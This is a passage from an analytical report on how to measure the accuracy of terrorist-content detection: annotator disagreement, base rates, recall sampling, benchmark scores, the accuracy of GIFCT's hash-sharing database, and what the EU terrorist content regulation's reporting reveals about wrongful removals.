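A program's score also depends on whose labels the testers treat as correct. *Beyond Dataset Creation* (Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2024) examines an EU-funded collection of jihadist, far-right and other radical posts in English, French and Arabic. A specialist contractor had rated each post on a five-level scale for how strongly it called for action. Two trained linguists then re-rated the French posts and a large part of the English ones. Kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.43 for French and 0.13 for English on this scale.

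The researchers trained a model on the contractor's French labels and scored it by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all the categories. The model scored 65.7% against the contractor's labels on the test posts, but 52.6% on the same posts against the majority label of all three annotators. Testers can show this difference by reporting a score against each set of labels and keeping disputed items as a separate group.

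Simple labelling mistakes matter more as the target becomes rarer. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing service Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. A language model labels a sample every day, and staff check its work against human labels. If the true share is θ, and the labeller has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the measured share is

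*r*θ + *f*(1 − θ).

When the true share of violating items (θ) and the labeller's false positive rate (*f*) are both 0.1%, about half of the apparent violations are labelling mistakes. At ten terrorist items per million, the same labeller would report about 1,010 per million, nearly all of them harmless. Dobi and colleagues can correct for this by subtracting *f* from the measured share and dividing by *r* − *f*, where *r* is the labeller's true positive rate. But the correction needs a very exact value of *f*. At ten items per million, estimating *f* as 0.101% instead of 0.1% would reduce the corrected share to about zero. Human labellers make mistakes too, so the same arithmetic applies to them.

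### Fixing the threshold in advance

Choosing between versions of a tool on the test data carries the same danger as choosing a threshold on it, which ASI may have done. Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), who won the 2026 GermEval contest, documented an example in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*. They combined nine fine-tuned language models that voted on each tweet. They chose the combination by repeatedly training models on four fifths of the data and scoring them on the remaining fifth. The organisers kept the labels of the real test secret.

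The team submitted six versions. In the task of sorting tweets about violence into six categories, the internal score rose from 51.6% for the first version to 66.3% for the last, while the score on the secret test fell from 53.4% to 51.1%. Across all four tasks, the internal scores were a fairly good guide to the secret test scores, with an average gap of 3.3 points, but they were a poor guide where the categories were smallest. The training data had only 27 tweets glorifying violence, so the test probably had about seven, and those seven determined a sixth of the score.

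Ofcom suggested setting aside a "withheld" dataset to keep the final test data away from developers. Where it could not find enough separate sources, it considered testing again on material collected after the developer had applied for accreditation.

### Finding what the tool missed

Recall is much harder to measure than the false positive rate. If ten in every million uploads are terrorist content and a classifier has 94% recall, a random sample of a million uploads contains 0.6 missed items on average. Experts who labelled the whole sample perfectly would more likely than not find no missed items.

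Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, showed that the number of random labels required grows in inverse proportion to the base rate. If *R* is recall, *b* the base rate and *w* the margin of error that testers will accept, they need about

*n* = 1.96² × *R*(1 − *R*) ÷ (*w*² × *b*).

Measuring a recall of 94% to within five percentage points requires about 87 terrorist items. If ten in every million uploads are terrorist content, experts would have to label about 8.7 million random uploads to find that many. Checking only flagged items wouldn't help, because the classifier's misses are all among the unflagged ones.

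Testers can label fewer items by sampling more heavily where terrorist content is likely and then correcting for the uneven sampling. They divide uploads into bands by score, label a different share of each band, and weight each find by the number of uploads it represents. The table gives invented figures for a million uploads.

| Score | Uploads | Labelled | Terrorist items found | Weight | Estimated total |
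|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 144 | 144 | 94 | 1 | 94 |
| Just below it | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Everything lower | 996,856 | 5,000 | 0 | about 199 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 94 out of 100, and it took 6,144 labels instead of a million. However, the zero in the bottom row is weak evidence, because finding nothing in 5,000 items is consistent with a rate of up to 0.06%. At that rate, the band would hold about 600 missed items and recall would be 13%. Experts would have to label about 300,000 of the band's items to show that it held fewer than ten missed items.

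Two refinements of the method spread the labels better. Marchant and Rubinstein label in batches and use each batch to decide where to sample next. Pinterest selects items with probability proportional to their views multiplied by their risk score, and adds a small constant to the score so that low-scoring items can still be chosen. Neither refinement removes the uncertainty about a huge band in which testers find almost nothing. If testers use scores from the tool they are testing, a new style of propaganda that it fails to recognise will fall in the bottom band, where they look least. Scores from a different tool, or user reports, would give them a better chance of finding it.

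Meta has the same difficulty with far more data. It samples views and counts those of content that breaks its rules, including any its systems missed or caught too late. According to Meta's *Prevalence* (2025), reviewers often find too few examples of the rarest violations for an estimate, so the company gives only an upper limit. It uses the example of a limit of 0.04% of views for terrorist propaganda, or 400 per million. That limit would be equally true of a service with ten such views per million and one with 300.

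### Extremist text in language-model training data

Nikolaev and Mattheis faced this problem when they estimated how much extremist text is in language models' training data. They randomly sampled 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text. Four language models classified the documents under each of three definitions, then under a combined prompt that asked whether a text met any of them. A model that follows instructions should flag more texts under the combined prompt. Llama 3.3 flagged fewer than it had under Berger's definition alone, and the researchers judged it unreliable.

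GPT-4o mini, another language model, then rechecked every flagged text. It upheld 217 of the 390 that Gemma 4 had flagged under the combined prompt. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, read 30 of the upheld texts, ten for each definition, and judged ten to be extremist and six to be hate speech. The other 14 included news reports about terrorism and political arguments from outside Europe and North America that were impossible to judge without context.

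From this the researchers concluded that roughly half of the upheld texts were extremist or hateful, or about 100 in 200,000 (one in 2,000). Extremist texts alone would be closer to one in 2,800. Dolma has about five billion documents, excluding computer code, so even if the estimate were ten times too high, it would still contain hundreds of thousands of such texts.

Nikolaev and Mattheis call their figure a lower bound because nobody rechecked the documents the models rejected. They thought a small random recheck would be of little use, and the arithmetic supports them. If the models had missed another 100 texts, a recheck of 1,000 rejected documents would have found at least one only about 40% of the time. The expert reading adds an error that could make the figure too high or too low. Experts confirmed 16 of 30 texts, so the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 70%, or about 80 to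 150 documents.

The rate applies to a collection of mostly web text and could be very different on a social network or video host. The study also suggests a reason to keep test sets private. Language models memorise some of their training text, so a test made of published manifestos might partly measure memorisation.

### Shortcuts that flatter a tool

Proper tests are expensive, and the common ways to save money nearly all make a tool look better than it is.

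A test on equal numbers of terrorist and harmless items can greatly overstate a tool's precision in use. A tool with 94% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 99% on such a set. On a service with ten terrorist items per million, the same tool would flag nine or ten terrorist items and about 10,000 harmless ones in every million, a precision of about 0.1%.

If a test's harmless items leave out sermons, documentaries and other material that resembles extremist content, the test will miss the false positives a tool is most likely to produce.

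Some companies may count only successful appeals as errors. Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000 removals are wrong, and users successfully appeal 10 of them. The service would report an error rate of 1% when the true rate is 10%.

Test data can also be too close to the training data. The GermEval 2025 sample of 11,551 tweets consisted of 54 posts and the comments on them. The organisers split the tweets at random, within each category, into training and test sets, so comments on the same post, which are often about the same event and use the same phrases, could appear in both. The training data also included the practice data that the organisers released to entrants. Seemann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FI-CODE@GermEval Shared Task 2025*, removed this overlap before training their models. Contestants who didn't would have seen inflated practice scores.

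### HateDay

The best evidence of how much such shortcuts matter comes from hate speech, because nobody has published a comparable test for terrorist content. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sampled from nearly every tweet posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million, drawing 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and all three agreed on 93.4% of them. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

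The researchers ran public hate speech detectors and two small language models on these samples, on existing academic datasets, and on HateCheck, a set of test cases written to probe known weaknesses. They scored each detector by average precision, which summarises its precision across all levels of recall. The mean score was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

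Part of the drop comes from how average precision is calculated. A detector that ranked tweets at random would have an average precision equal to the base rate, so the score falls as hate becomes rarer even if the detector is no worse at telling hateful tweets from others. But moderators have to work at the real base rate, and the researchers also found mistakes that would not show up in easier data. Offensive tweets that attacked no protected group made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Other false positives quoted hate speech to criticise it.

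The best detector for each language averaged 23.1% across five European languages but only 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. The number of labelled examples available did not explain the differences between languages. Detectors did better where the groups covered by academic datasets matched those attacked on Twitter.

Tonneau and colleagues also calculated how many hateful tweets moderators would catch by reviewing those that the best public detectors scored highest. Reviewing the top 1% of a day's tweets would catch only 20% to 40% of the hateful ones in most samples. Reviewing the top 10% would catch 70% to 90% in most samples, but for English that means reviewing 5.1 million tweets a day.

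The results don't transfer directly to terrorism. Official Islamic State videos have logos and songs that make them easier to recognise than an insult. But terrorist content is probably rarer than hate speech, which lowers precision further. The test covered text only, and platforms' private tools may do better than public ones. Some of the samples also contained few hateful tweets. The Kenyan one had only 31, so a measured recall of 50% there would have a margin of error of about 18 points.

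### Published scores for extremist content

Academic tests of extremist content detection report F1 scores of roughly 55% to 90%, on data where the target is far more common than on any ordinary service. The target's shares of the data come from Bullard's *abullardUR@GermEval Shared Task 2025* (2025) for the 2025 contest and from Steigerwald and colleagues for 2026. The last two rows come from *IYKYK*, in which de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether a word belonged to the slang of two extremist forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels.

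| Test | Share in the target categories | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| GermEval 2025, calls to action | 9.7% | 87% |
| GermEval 2025, attacks on the democratic order | 15.8% | 71% |
| GermEval 2025, violence (yes or no) | 7.2% | 87% |
| GermEval 2026, calls to action | 9.1% | 89.6% |
| GermEval 2026, attacks on the democratic order | 12.8% | 71.6% |
| GermEval 2026, violence (six categories) | 3.2% | 54.8% |
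| Stormfront slang | 13% | 64.4% |
| Incels slang | 46% | 80.0% |

The GermEval scores are macro-F1 and the slang scores are ordinary F1. The target categories are also broader than terrorism. A call to action may be an invitation to a lawful demonstration, and nine in ten of the 2026 tweets in the democratic-order categories were lawful criticism of the government.

The slang results show how much the base rate can inflate a model's score. A program that called every word slang would have an F1 score of 63% on the Incels words and 23% on the Stormfront words. The best model beat that program by 17 points on Incels and by 41 on Stormfront, although it scored lower on Stormfront.

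Researchers disagree about whether it is better to prompt a large language model or to train a smaller one on labelled examples. In *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 classified far-right and far-left posts better with no training examples than a trained BERT, an older kind of model. Steigerwald and colleagues found the opposite for newer models, with training raising the score of their largest model by an average of 20 points over the best prompt they could find. Many of the models in these tests are smaller or older than the strongest systems of late 2026, which could well score higher.

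Even a high score on such data would be weak evidence that a program's false positive rate is low enough for a large service. The 2026 test for calls to action had 2,982 tweets, of which about 2,700 were presumably harmless. If a program had flagged none of those, its false positive rate could still have been 0.11%, more than twenty times the Home Office figure. The winning score of 89.6% is roughly what a program with 85% recall and a 2.5% false positive rate would achieve on that data. If that program screened a million uploads that included ten terrorist items, it would flag about 25,000 harmless ones, and about one flag in 3,000 would be correct.

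## How accurate is the GIFCT hash-sharing database?

As of 2022, member companies had commented on fewer than 2% of the hashes in GIFCT's database of known terrorist files, and the comments supported 94% of those entries. This is the closest thing to an error rate for the database, but it covers only whether a file belongs on the list. How often the database leads to wrong removals also depends on how each company compares files and what it does with a match.

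### Government pressure and the founding of the database

In December 2015 the European Commission set up the EU Internet Forum, where ministers pressed technology companies to remove terrorist material faster. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared hash database in December 2016, a few days before the forum's second meeting. In June 2017 the British and French leaders, Theresa May and Emmanuel Macron, said they would explore legal liability for companies that failed to remove such content. The four companies founded GIFCT later that month. They therefore built the database while governments were openly discussing legislation.

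GIFCT became an independent non-profit in 2020, but Facebook was still hosting the database when Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan (2021), in *Human Rights Assessment*, reviewed GIFCT's work for the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility). GIFCT (2022) reported that it had since taken over management of the database and withdrawn access from five non-member companies.

Only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database or add hashes to it. Governments have no access. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the organisation had 39 members at the end of 2025, up from 33 a year earlier. Anthropic, TikTok, Roblox, Snap, SoundCloud, GitHub and 4D Hype joined during the year. X, a founding member as Twitter, left to concentrate on its own safety work.

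Members don't have to use the database. GIFCT lists 23 companies and services that were connected to the database or in the process of connecting, and none of the seven new members is among them. Their joining is therefore little evidence so far of how widely companies use the hashes.

### What qualifies, and what members do with a match

At first the database held only images and videos from groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. After the Christchurch mosque attacks of March 2019, GIFCT added footage that attackers make of their own violence. A review in 2021 led it to add attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda publications. Bystanders' videos of attacks do not qualify for inclusion.

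GIFCT says that a company that finds a match sends the upload to a human reviewer, who applies the company's own rules. A new hash does not automatically remove anything on another member's service. But each company decides how to use the database, and GIFCT does not publish how many review every match.

Allison-Hope and colleagues found that large companies treated the database as a source of tips to supplement their own systems, while it greatly increased the amount of content that smaller companies removed. Some of the people they consulted feared that small companies would delete matches without reviewing them. Others who knew those companies said that staff often did review matches, because small companies without automated moderation have to use people.

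### Distance and the match threshold

GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* lists PDQ for images and TMK for videos as the perceptual hashing methods, and TLSH for the text of PDF documents. PDQ shrinks a picture to a small grey version and measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark in it. The hash is a string of 256 digits, with a 1 for each pattern stronger than the median and a 0 for each of the others.

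The distance between two such hashes is the number of positions at which they differ. The table illustrates this with invented 16-digit hashes. The listed picture has the hash 1011 0010 1110 0101.

| Uploaded picture | Hash | Distance from the listed picture |
|---|---|---|
| Copy saved at lower quality | 1011 0110 1110 0101 | 1 |
| Slightly cropped copy | 1011 0110 1010 0111 | 3 |
| Different picture with a similar layout | 1001 0010 0110 1100 | 4 |
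| Copy with a thick border and a caption | 1111 1010 1100 0000 | 5 |
| Unrelated holiday picture | 0010 1011 0110 1100 | 7 |

If the service counts a distance of 3 or less as a match, it catches two of the three copies and makes no false matches. If it raises the limit to 5, it catches the third copy but also flags the different picture with a similar layout. Setting a classifier's threshold involves the same trade-off.

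PDQ is commonly set to match two images if their hashes differ in no more than 31 of 256 digits. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 digits on average. If each digit matched at random with even odds, the chance of a difference of 31 or less would be about one in 10³⁷. But real pictures are not random. Two photographs of printed pages, or two plain flags, share much of their light and dark structure whatever the words or emblems mean. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* explains that the method compares how images look, not what they depict, so similar pictures of different things can match.

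The number of false matches also grows with the length of the list. Suppose, for illustration, that two unrelated pictures fell within the limit once in every trillion comparisons. A service that compared 100 million pictures a day with each of 329,000 listed ones would make about 33 trillion comparisons and get about 33 false matches a day. That would be a false positive rate of about 0.00003%, well below the 0.005% that the Home Office reported for its classifier. GIFCT's members run the comparisons on their own services, and GIFCT does not publish their false match rates.

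### Wrong entries and lawful copies

A service can also remove a harmless post even when the hashes work perfectly. The database may include a file that doesn't meet GIFCT's criteria, and every copy of that file will match. Or the file may be real propaganda that a journalist, researcher or human rights group has posted for a lawful purpose.

Companies can reduce false matches by lowering the distance limit or choosing a better method. Incorrect database entries must be deleted, since they remain wrong at any limit. Identifying lawful copies of propaganda requires a reviewer to look at the account and the caption, because the hash contains neither.

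GIFCT disclosed one clear case of a wrong entry in 2022. A member had added two hashes of a music video that contained nothing violent, graphic or explicit. Another company disputed the hashes, and the member reviewed and removed them. GIFCT did not say how long they had been in the database or how many uploads had matched them.

A single wrong entry can cause many wrong matches if the file is popular. Suppose a list has 1,000 entries, of which 999 are propaganda and one is a harmless music video. If users upload each piece of propaganda ten times a month and the music video 10,000 times, the service gets 9,990 correct matches and 10,000 wrong ones. The wrong entry is 0.1% of the list but produces about half of the matches. An audit would therefore have to weight each entry by how often it matches.

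### What the list contains

The database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025. Many of these come from slightly different versions of the same file, so GIFCT also counts distinct items, meaning groups of files that look identical or nearly identical to a person. The earlier figures in the table come from GIFCT's reports for 2022 and 2024, the latter cited as GIFCT (2025).

| | 2022 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
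|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | 2.1 million | 2.3 million | 2.4 million |
| Distinct items | 370,000 | 408,000 | 408,000 |
| Distinct images | 280,000 | 330,000 | 329,000 |
| Distinct videos | 90,000 | 78,000 | 79,000 |
| Distinct texts from PDFs | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Share of hashes with members' feedback | 1.6% | 2% | 2% |

GIFCT says members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025, but the number of distinct items did not change. Either most of the new hashes were further versions of files already on the list, or removals cancelled out the new items. The number of texts has stayed at about 200 since 2022, although GIFCT had planned to start listing branded publications in 2023. GIFCT's counts are also not entirely consistent. *Our Impact in 2023* gave about 390,000 distinct items for that year, but the growth of 38,000 GIFCT reported for 2024 implies 370,000.

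About 92% of the hashes have a label for the type of behaviour. Glorification of terrorist acts accounts for 75.6% of the labelled hashes, graphic violence for 16.0%, recruitment and instruction for 6.3%, and imminent credible threats for 2.1%. Glorification leaves the most to a reviewer's judgement, since it covers anything that praises, condones or celebrates an attack after the event. GIFCT acknowledges that specialists do not always choose the same label, even within one company. A manifesto, for example, can both glorify one attack and give instructions for another.

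About 13% of the hashes come from footage of 13 attacks. A video of a 2022 killing in Udaipur, India, accounts for 119,764 hashes, and the Christchurch video for 90,772. The Udaipur footage made up 10.3% of the database in 2022, or roughly 214,000 hashes, so members have since removed nearly half of them. GIFCT has said that members removed hashes "deemed no longer needed" during 2024, but it does not distinguish redundant hashes from wrong ones.

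GIFCT activates its incident response when an attack has a significant online element. It did so 14 times in 2025, up from seven in 2024. GIFCT broadened its incident response framework in September 2025, which may explain part of the increase. Only some types of activation allow members to share hashes of an attacker's footage. Four activations did so in 2024, but only two in 2025, after stabbings in Pirkkala, Finland, and Odintsovo, near Moscow. GIFCT's latest list of past activations includes only five for 2024, leaving out Mumbai and Aleppo, which its previous report counted.

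### What members' feedback can and cannot measure

Members can record disagreement with an entry, and other members see this when they decide whether to use the hash. By 2022 members had given feedback on 34,014 hashes, which represented about 9,000 distinct items. They agreed that 94% of these hashes met the criteria and disputed the rest. They agreed on all of the hashes from attackers' footage.

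GIFCT labelled the disputed hashes "False Positives" and reported them as about 0.097% of the whole database. That percentage has the wrong denominator, because it counts every unchecked hash as correct. Members disputed roughly 2,000 hashes, or 6% of those they commented on. Applying that rate to all 2.1 million hashes would give about 125,000 wrong entries, but GIFCT warns against this calculation because members did not choose the hashes at random. A company is more likely to comment when a match surprises it, which would make errors look more common than they are. But companies with similar rules may agree on an entry that an outside expert would reject, which would hide errors.

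GIFCT attributes many disputes to differences between companies' policies, so the 6% is best read as a measure of disagreement rather than error. It doesn't measure the database's precision in use, because nobody counted how many uploads matched each hash or how many of the matching posts were lawful.

GIFCT does not hold the original files and cannot check entries itself, so in 2022 it asked several members to review random samples of hashes they had added earlier. The samples covered content from UN-listed groups, footage from attacks, and hashes that another member had disputed. The companies reported no significant errors. They found a very small number of wrong labels and an even smaller number of entries that did not meet the criteria, which they corrected or removed. GIFCT did not publish the sample sizes or the number of errors.

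The exercise has other weaknesses. Each company checked its own hashes, and some could not check them all because they had deleted the original files. Errors were only slightly more common among hashes that had received feedback from another member than among the rest. This suggests either that most disputes were about policy or that companies tended to uphold their own earlier decisions.

In 2022 GIFCT planned to increase the use of feedback, but the share of hashes with feedback was still about 2% at the end of 2025. For that year GIFCT said only that the "vast majority" of the feedback was in agreement, so the 94% from 2022 remains the latest agreement rate.

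### The criticisms and GIFCT's replies

BSR's assessment is the most detailed outside review of the database. GIFCT paid for it, but BSR kept editorial control. Between December 2020 and May 2021, its researchers consulted GIFCT's members and about 40 other people and organisations, including civil society groups, academics, governments, and victims of terrorism and of excessive removals. They made 47 recommendations covering all of GIFCT's work.

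Because a few large companies add most of the hashes, critics feared that these companies would spread their own rules and mistakes to the rest of the internet. Ofcom's recommendation that services match uploads against known terrorism content would make shared lists more important. GIFCT responds that each member makes its own decision about every match, but this is a safeguard only where somebody looks at the post. Allison-Hope and colleagues therefore recommended that companies review content before listing it, ideally with two members of staff and a senior colleague's approval.

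They also found that only the company that added a hash could remove it. A user who wins an appeal on one service gets the post back there, but the hash stays on the list and can match the same file elsewhere. BSR proposed automatically suspending a hash after a certain number of disputes until GIFCT had reviewed it. GIFCT's descriptions of removals up to 2025 still show members removing their own hashes and don't mention automatic suspension. GIFCT has not explained who now reviews the hashes X added before it left.

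Outsiders cannot inspect the database. A hash is a string of digits from which nobody can reconstruct the picture, and companies face legal limits on keeping copies of terrorist material. GIFCT presents the irreversibility of hashes as a privacy protection, but it also means that a journalist whose photograph is in the database has no way to find out. GIFCT has responded by publishing its criteria, a code of conduct and more detailed figures each year. BSR had asked for more, including the number of hashes disputed and removed, with reasons, and the number that governments had suggested. It also wanted member companies to disclose how many removals the database led to and how many of the affected users appealed. In 2022 GIFCT marked a process for agreeing on such measures "for further consideration".

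Critics also said the list was biased against Muslims, because it was based on the UN sanctions list, which covers only al-Qaeda, Islamic State and groups linked to them. GIFCT said in its response to BSR, *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Preventing Terrorist and Violent Extremist Exploitation* (2021), that it was widening the criteria to address bias in the counter-terrorism field.

The only relevant published breakdown of the database by ideology is weak evidence of its balance. In 2022, 96.6% of the hashes with an ideology label were Islamist and 1.6% were white supremacist, an imbalance GIFCT attributed to the database's origins. But the label was optional, and only 0.05% of the hashes, or about 1,000, had one. These were unrepresentative, since hashes from the far-right attacks in Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo made up 9.3% of all hashes at the time. The hashes from those attacks mostly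 represent copies of a few videos, so the far-right share of distinct items would be much smaller. The 2024 and 2025 reports give no breakdown by ideology, so it is impossible to tell whether the wider criteria have changed the balance.

Even an accurate breakdown of the database by ideology would not show whether the errors are biased. Most entries could be Islamist because Islamic State produced more propaganda than other groups. Testing for bias would require the share of wrong entries and wrong removals in each category, which GIFCT has not published.

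### What GIFCT did about BSR's recommendations

GIFCT carried out several of BSR's recommendations. It adopted a human rights policy, wrote human rights commitments into the database's code of conduct and took over managing the database from Meta. It also widened its criteria and based them more on behaviour than on lists of groups. At the end of 2025 it added Discord and Twitch to its board, which had consisted of its four founders. *2025* (2025), GIFCT's review of the year, linked this change to BSR's advice.

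Nobody appears to have published an outside audit of the hashes. BSR found a near-consensus that GIFCT needed one, and recommended that a third party review the database every year, with public results and the power to challenge entries. GIFCT's 2022 progress table had no entry for this recommendation, and the database sections of its 2024 and 2025 reports mention no such audit.

The nearest equivalent to an audit of the database's contents is a 2024 review of its inclusion criteria, led by START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland. START's researchers held sessions with member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations, and recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate. GIFCT (2025) said it would act on the recommendations that year. A review of the criteria can show whether the rules are clear, but not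 whether the 408,000 items in the database comply with them.

An audit would not need a large sample. If reviewers drew 1,000 distinct items at random and found no wrong entries, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of all items were wrong. Getting access to the original files would be harder. US law limits how long companies can keep most removed content (90 days, according to BSR), and a central archive of terrorist material would be an attractive target for hackers.

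BSR thought the most practical short-term option was to compare the hashes with a separate collection of known terrorist content, such as the one kept by Tech Against Terrorism. This could confirm that many entries were correct, but it would be much worse at finding incorrect ones, because a hash with no match in the collection might belong to a harmless music video or to propaganda the collection had missed.

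## What do the EU's reporting rules reveal about errors?

The EU's reporting rules show how much suspected terrorist content authorities and companies take down, but very little about how much they take down by mistake. Under the EU's terrorist content regulation, authorities must count their removal orders, and online services must count removals, complaints and reinstatements. Neither has to check a sample of the removed items for mistakes. The closest thing to an error figure comes from the audio platform SoundCloud, which reinstated nine of the 15,766 items that its automated tools removed in 2023. That count includes only mistakes that users complained about and the company accepted. A second law, the Digital Services Act, requires companies to publish error rates for their automated moderation but does not define how to calculate them.

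### What the regulation requires

Regulation 2021/784 has applied since 7 June 2022 to services that store and publish what users upload, including foreign ones that operate in the EU. It defines terrorist content through the offences in the EU's 2017 directive on combating terrorism, such as inciting or threatening an attack. Material that people publish for education, journalism, art, research or counter-terrorism is exempt, as are polemical or controversial views in public debate. A tool that examines only the file can't determine whether an exemption applies.

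A national authority can order a service to delete a named item, or block it throughout the EU, within one hour. A service that has never received an order gets at least 12 hours' notice of the procedure. A service can delay only if the order contains obvious errors or the service is technically unable to comply. If it thinks the content is lawful, it must comply first and then go to court, or ask the authority in the country where it is established to examine the order. That authority can cancel the order and have the item put back. A service that persistently misses the deadline risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

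An authority can also declare a service "exposed to terrorist content", for example after two removal orders in 12 months. The service must then take specific measures of its own choosing. Under Article 5(8), authorities can't make it use automated tools or monitor everything its users post. If it uses such tools, people must oversee them to keep lawful material from being removed, but the regulation sets no minimum accuracy. Users can complain about removals resulting from these measures, and the service must reinstate wrongly removed items.

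Services that acted against terrorist content must publish a report on the previous year before 1 March, and authorities report annually on their own decisions. The table shows what can be counted from these reports.

| Duty | What it makes countable | What it leaves uncounted |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour removal orders | Orders, missed deadlines, refusals | Orders against lawful content |
| Review by courts or a second authority | Orders examined or cancelled | Wrong orders that nobody contested |
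| Specific measures | Items removed | Lawful items among them, and terrorist items missed |
| Human oversight of automated tools | Nothing | Flags that reviewers rejected |
| Complaints and reinstatement | Complaints, outcomes, items put back | Wrong removals without a complaint |
| Exemptions for journalism, research and education | Nothing | Exempt items removed |

The flags that reviewers rejected would be especially useful, because together with the confirmed flags they would give the tool's precision.

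Most removals happen outside this system. According to *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a study by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), companies find the vast majority of terrorist content with their own tools and remove it under their own terms. Authorities also send "referrals", which alert a company to an item and let the company decide whether to remove it. The regulation allows referrals but does not require authorities to report them.

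### Orders, refusals and court challenges

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) records at least 349 removal orders sent by the end of 2023. Germany sent 249 of them, Spain 62, France 26, Austria 8, and Czechia and Romania 2 each. Only 18 of the 27 member states had sent the Commission information, so the total may have been higher.

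The Commission's evaluation of the regulation, due in 2026, has appeared. InfoEUROPA's *Evaluación Reglamento sobre contenidos terroristas en línea* (2026), a notice from the University of Valencia, dates it 26 November. The newer totals in the table come from The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026), a news report on the evaluation. The last two rows of the right-hand column come from FRA.

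| | By the end of 2023 | Newer figure |
|---|---|---|
| Removal orders | At least 349 | Over 3,400 (July 2023 to October 2026) |
| Referrals through Europol's platform | At least 14,615 (from July 2023) | Almost 190,000 (July 2023 to October 2026) |
| Response to orders | All but 10 within the hour | Content taken down in 92% of cases (as of April 2025) |
| Court challenges to orders | None | None found by the end of 2024 |
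| Orders cancelled by a second authority | None | None known to the officials FRA interviewed |

One company was responsible for all ten late removals. The 92% is a compliance rate, so it doesn't measure how many orders were correct. The remaining 8% may include orders that companies ignored, orders for items that had already disappeared, and orders with formal defects.

Referrals outnumber orders by more than 50 to one, and only a referral lets a company reject an authority's judgement before removing anything. The rate at which companies refuse referrals would therefore be informative if authorities published it with reasons. Germany's 2023 report gave a removal rate of 79.6%, so about a fifth of its referrals did not lead to removal. Some companies may have disagreed with the police, and others may not have answered.

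The absence of successful challenges is weak evidence that the orders were right. A second authority has to examine an order only if the company or the user asks, and some officials said they rarely looked closely because they trusted their foreign colleagues. One told FRA, "I don't always open the file to see the content." Officials attributed the lack of court cases to the material being plainly terrorist. Experts from civil society and some companies pointed to obstacles to challenging an order. A company might not tell users clearly why a post was removed, and an authority can temporarily forbid it to do so. A user has to sue in the country that issued the order, and a post about current events may be useless by the time a court restores it.

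An absence of court cases is weak evidence that few orders were wrong. Suppose authorities had issued 1,000 orders, 50 of them were wrong, and each person wrongly affected had a 2% chance of going to court. The chance of no court case would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

### EDRi's objections to the 2024 report

Commission official Olivier Onidi drew a more positive conclusion from the same zeros, telling the European Parliament's civil liberties committee that there was "no evidence that the legislation has compromised individual rights". European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, countered in its submission to the evaluation that the lack of challenges was itself worrying, because it suggested that users and companies neither understood nor used the safeguards (EDRi, 2024).

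EDRi also noted that Germany issued all 249 of its orders after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, when the German authorities were restricting pro-Palestinian protests and events. The Commission had described the targets of only 27 orders, which were for propaganda by Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. EDRi was right that the public could not judge the other 222, but the missing descriptions do not show that those orders targeted lawful posts.

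Its other evidence concerned the quality of orders. Meta had received requests for both Facebook and Instagram through the channel for removal orders, but it considered few of the Facebook requests valid and none of the Instagram ones. It removed or blocked content in response to only some of the valid orders. EDRi took this as a sign that the authorities were poorly prepared. However, a request can be invalid for purely formal reasons, so Meta's figures are not a count of mistakes about content.

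EDRi asked the Commission to withdraw the regulation and rely on the Digital Services Act. The Commission does not appear to have replied publicly. It had already put off judging the safeguards until its evaluation, for which it asked FRA to study the effects on rights. It also commissioned a study of all 27 member states up to the end of 2024. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, worked on this study with the consultancy Ecorys and two other firms, and describes it in *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2021/784 addressing the dissemination of terrorist content online*. The European Commission (2026) said in February that it would consider revising the regulation on the basis of the evaluation.

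### SoundCloud's nine reinstatements

According to FRA, the Commission's 2024 report was wrong to state that no service had yet been declared exposed to terrorist content and that the duty to take specific measures therefore applied to no one. Germany's Federal Network Agency had declared SoundCloud exposed in 2023, after two removal orders, and judged the company's measures appropriate for curbing terrorist content.

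SoundCloud's report for 2023 is therefore the first to show what automated tools did under specific measures. According to EDRi's reading of the report, the tools removed 15,766 items, users appealed against 100 of the removals, and SoundCloud reinstated nine. EDRi argued that the tools' false positive rate was "undoubtedly greater than 0.6%", but 0.6% is the share of removals that users appealed against. Calculating a false positive rate requires the number of harmless tracks SoundCloud screened, which EDRi does not give.

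SoundCloud reinstated nine items, or 0.06% of the removals, which is the minimum share that were wrong by its own judgement. There is no useful maximum. If 5% of the removals had been wrong, the tools would have deleted 788 lawful items and appeals would have restored about one in 88 of them. Applying the 9% success rate of the appeals to all removals would give about 1,400 mistakes, but people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

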